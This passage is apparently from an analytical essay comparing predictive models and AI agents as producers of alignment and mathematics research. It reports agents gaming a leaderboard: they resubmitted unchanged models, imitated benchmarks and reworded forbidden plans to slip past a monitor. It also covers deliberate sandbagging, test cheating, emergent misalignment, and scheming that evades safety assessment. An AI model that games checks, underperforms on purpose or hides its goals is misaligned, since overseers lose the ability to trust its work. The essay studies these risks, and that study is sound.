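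Heitzig's own solution is to report a range chosen by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, one end is the probability if the oracle gives no answer, and the other is the fixed point that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the startup has a 40 percent chance without any answer, and repeated answers would lower it to 10 percent, the oracle reports "10 to 40 percent". This works well for a probability, but a range of possible papers would be hard to use.

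*Joint Scoring Rules* instead suggests asking for a separate prediction for each action the reader might take. A team choosing between two methods could ask what it will publish if it tries the first, and separately what it will publish if it tries the second. Since the prediction affects the outcome only through the team's reaction, fixing the reaction stops the prediction from changing the outcome. But the team would have to specify its reaction in some detail, because a predicted paper full of new ideas can change much more than the choice of method.

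More modestly, the model could choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving an oracle a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. Funders pay for its choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The answer is too short to contain a manipulative argument, but people have to do the research themselves.

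### Training text from a simulation

Even a model that ignored its own influence could assign some probability to its training text coming from a simulation run by a future AI. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the world inside it.

A coincidence that fits the prompt is evidence of a simulation. If a random draw hides one answer in 100 and its result is the one the prompt requires, the odds of a simulation can rise by a factor of as much as 100, while a coin flip can at most double them. People in the predicted world could reach the same conclusion about themselves and start behaving differently.

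A model doesn't need the simulation hypothesis to predict its training text, so it may never represent that hypothesis. But if the model has learned a very general method of searching for explanations, simulations will be among the explanations it finds. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a model that recognizes the possibility and refuses to let the simulators influence it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They think this would probably require training something more like an agent, which they hoped to avoid by using a predictor.

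## Research produced by AI agents instead of predicted humans

Hubinger and colleagues wanted a predictor so that nobody would have to rely on an agent, but by 2026 AI companies were getting new research from agents. An agent here is a language model that searches the web, writes and runs code, and reads the results before choosing its next step. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. The user doesn't have to invent a human author or a future date, because the system does the work openly as an AI.

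An agent can also run an experiment, at least if it can be done on a computer, whereas a model predicting a paper has to guess the result.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures of language models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they picked a small open model and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for a training method that would reduce the failure.

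Four agents first survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each picks a method and describes it in a short paper before any results exist, so it can't adjust its reasons afterwards. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the result.

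The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 60 to 70 percent has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other scores 30 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A method that fails to improve either one of them scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualify methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

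For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements mostly held up in simulated multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

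The result is still awkward for the predictive approach, because a perfect predictor asked what these researchers would propose in a day would have returned the 30 ideas that lost. The prompt could instead give the imagined researchers a year to run experiments, but then the model would have to guess the results.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help either. Thirty such runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents tended to converge on one approach, and the imaginary papers of Ajith and colleagues were similarly less diverse than real ones. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more novel method did worse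 in the simulated conversations about sycophancy, though a similar change for power seeking gave much better results.

The agents also cheated, and a second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

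In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent in simulated audits for the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had all of Anthropic's training. An AI system can already do some of the alignment work on its successor, as long as someone has defined the failures and built a test for them.

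### 722 manuscripts from one model

Mathematics has a stricter test than any benchmark, and AI systems have produced far more new research there. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computation equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

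OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the prompts, and quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model. OpenAI does not hide the AI's authorship, however. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, states that it would be wrong to claim human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated entirely.

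Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the October papers by the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 are only the papers in which people found problems immediately, and the full collection will take much longer to read.

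Papers produced by AI agents can also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favorite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Jermyn wanted to run the proofs in his imagined textbook through a checker. If a program can verify a proof, it doesn't matter whether a human, an aligned AI or a misaligned one wrote it. The October release allows a partial test of this idea, because OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean.

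Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, so it would reject an argument broken by a sign error. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from those axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. A dishonest author could add a convenient axiom, but Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

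OpenAI's results differ in how much of this checking they allow.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten results on long-standing problems | A Lean proof of each |
| September | A case of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow | A paper and a Lean proof that do not match |
| October 6 | 372 families of results | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
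| October 26 | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast algorithms can be | The written proof and a Lean version |
| October 26 | Existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is used in particle physics | An announcement, with the proof withheld |

The August figure comes from noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), and the 42 percent from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 215 of the 372 had no Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable but some to have errors, possibly serious ones. Inc. Russia reports that the specialists checking the Exponential Time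 Hypothesis result asked OpenAI to publish the proof and its Lean version right away.

The kernel can't check whether a Lean proof matches the written paper, and in the Navier–Stokes result the two seem to differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, so the mismatch is probably harmless here. Still, a reader who trusted the paper because of its Lean certificate was relying on a check of an argument the paper doesn't contain.

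If a model might be misaligned, the safest procedure would be for people to write the theorem statement in Lean, the model to supply only a proof, and an isolated computer to report whether the proof passes. Nobody would read any text by the model, so it could influence only which theorems get proved. That could still matter, because a model able to solve all 4,000 problems could leave some unsolved on purpose. Sutherland has asked OpenAI, for reasons of open science, to publish the problems its model failed on. Such a list would also make a suspicious pattern easier to notice.

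The October release doesn't follow this procedure. People are reading the papers, because a mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem is true. Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the model posed them, people would also have to check that each formal statement means what they think it means and ask why the model chose it.

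### Research that no program can check

Very little alignment research consists of theorems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their example is the judgment that a new AI system isn't scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't test this directly by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much those reveal.

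Physicists corrected their belief in the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they could run experiments, be wrong and try again. But an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is a problem even if the research agents have no bad intentions. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, so the tested model can tell it is being tested. Current models also exaggerate their success when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default.

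A faithful prediction of human research would contain human mistakes, but they would be familiar ones, and training would not have selected them for getting past reviewers. This advantage over research by AI agents disappears if the model predicts an author who wants to deceive.

Studies can also all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each find a reassuring result that would be half as likely if the system were scheming. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the studies as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.1 percent, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption with a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results will be reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but thousands of AI-written studies could likewise add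 less confidence than their number suggests.

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem, since fixed benchmarks measure which methods work. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a new failure has no benchmark. As one remedy, they propose that developers train a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, using earlier generations as examples. They also suggest forecasting whether an expensive experiment will work before running it. Unlike a predicted textbook, both forecasts can later be compared with what happened.

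### The case for predictors and its critics

In 2023, it was reasonable to expect predictive models to keep up with other kinds of AI, because the best systems were language models trained mainly to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues argued that once a leading developer had shown what such a model could do, its competitors would have little reason to spend heavily on training a different kind of model.

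But the same reasoning worried them, because training a model is expensive while writing a prompt takes little effort. A careful developer would soon have competitors asking equally good models careless questions. Even people on the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they planned to retire. Both questions reach far enough into the future that a misaligned AI might have written the answer. The careful developer would therefore need to achieve something important quickly, while keeping its own staff from asking such questions.

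They suggested starting with something modest, such as a model that predicts one researcher who is in a good mood and has slept well. A long run of that researcher's best days could be very useful, and developers would learn how to write such prompts before the stakes rose.

About a year later, when the paper had received a muted response and most of its authors had moved on, a researcher still working on predictive models published a defense of them. The researcher argued that any agent that chooses actions by their consequences must be able to predict those consequences, so a strong predictor should be available whenever a strong agent is. The reverse also holds, because a fairly simple program around a predictor can turn it into an agent. Superhuman predictors and agents would then arrive at about the same time, and the first developer to have them would need to choose the predictor. The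 researcher thought perhaps the largest risk was that nobody would make this choice.

A critic replied that the method would have to beat ordinary fine-tuning with human feedback, and probably wouldn't. Suppose a fine-tuned model can already make safety research ten times faster. If careful prompting gets less help from the same model, people who rely on it must wait for a larger model to get the same help, and the larger model is more dangerous because it is more capable. Everybody else would also have to agree to wait. The defender mostly accepted this for current models but expected larger ones to come anyway. Fine-tuning would also become riskier with those models, because a model might only pretend to share its developers' goals.

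The critic seems to have been right about what developers would do. They kept predictive pre-training, added more and more reinforcement learning, and presented the result to users as an AI. It is less clear that prompting for human authors would have produced worse research, because the studies by Chen and colleagues and by OpenAI don't make that comparison. Chen and colleagues' setup could be used to make it if a base model wrote proposals under the names of experienced researchers and the same program trained and scored them alongside the agents' first attempts.

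### Which character the assistant plays

Hubinger and colleagues warned against having a model predict an AI, and asked whether developers could train models to predict humans without making the models less capable. They noted that dialogue systems were already being told to predict an AI instead. If today's assistants are still predictors, they are all predicting an AI character.

Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model. On their view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, because training in effect shifts the network toward the sort of character that would give that answer. This explains an odd result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began expressing a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The account explains this by the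 fact that people who sabotage code are more likely to be malicious in general. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change did not appear, since doing what a user asks is not a sign of malice.

Jermyn's Alice example and the wet street example follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a model starts with a 2 percent chance that the Assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned character would cheat on a given task half the time and an aligned one 2 percent of the time. If training rewards a single cheat, the chance of a misaligned Assistant rises to 34 percent. If the instructions allowed the shortcut, both characters would take it, so rewarding it would leave the chance at 2 percent. On this account, the 39 cheating attempts in Chen and colleagues' study would matter most if somebody used them as training examples.

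Marks and colleagues also report that internal features of the networks which respond to sycophancy or secrecy in ordinary text produce those traits in the Assistant when researchers activate them. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's fine-tuning had rewarded an interest in paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about AI, which suggests that the model drew on those stories for its idea of what a secretive AI would want.

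*A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, by contrast, compares AI systems to people, who infer who they are partly from their own past behavior and can reflect on it. It argues that this process isn't best described as choosing from a fixed set of personalities. It also predicts that humanlike identities will become unstable as AI systems get more room to reflect. If so, a character that looks settled after training could still change during a long research project.

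If the persona account is right and complete, the AI-author explanation no longer requires an impressive request to shift the model's prediction from a human author to an AI, because the author is an AI from the start. The kind of AI is still uncertain, but developers can supply far more evidence about it in training than a prompt could hold. They also supply it once for everybody, so a careless user has less opportunity to choose a dangerous author by accident, though the user can still ask the Assistant to write in someone else's voice. But good behavior in training, like the proofs in Alice's prompt, is weak evidence if a misaligned character would behave just as well while people were watching.

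If the account is wrong or incomplete, the network may have goals that don't show in the Assistant's personality. The objection about imagined authors would then matter less, because the real author would be an agent shaped by the later stages of training, where Hubinger placed most of the risk in his 2025 assessment. Rewriting the Assistant's character would not be enough, and developers would depend on catching bad work. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught some bad work, but the researchers caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.
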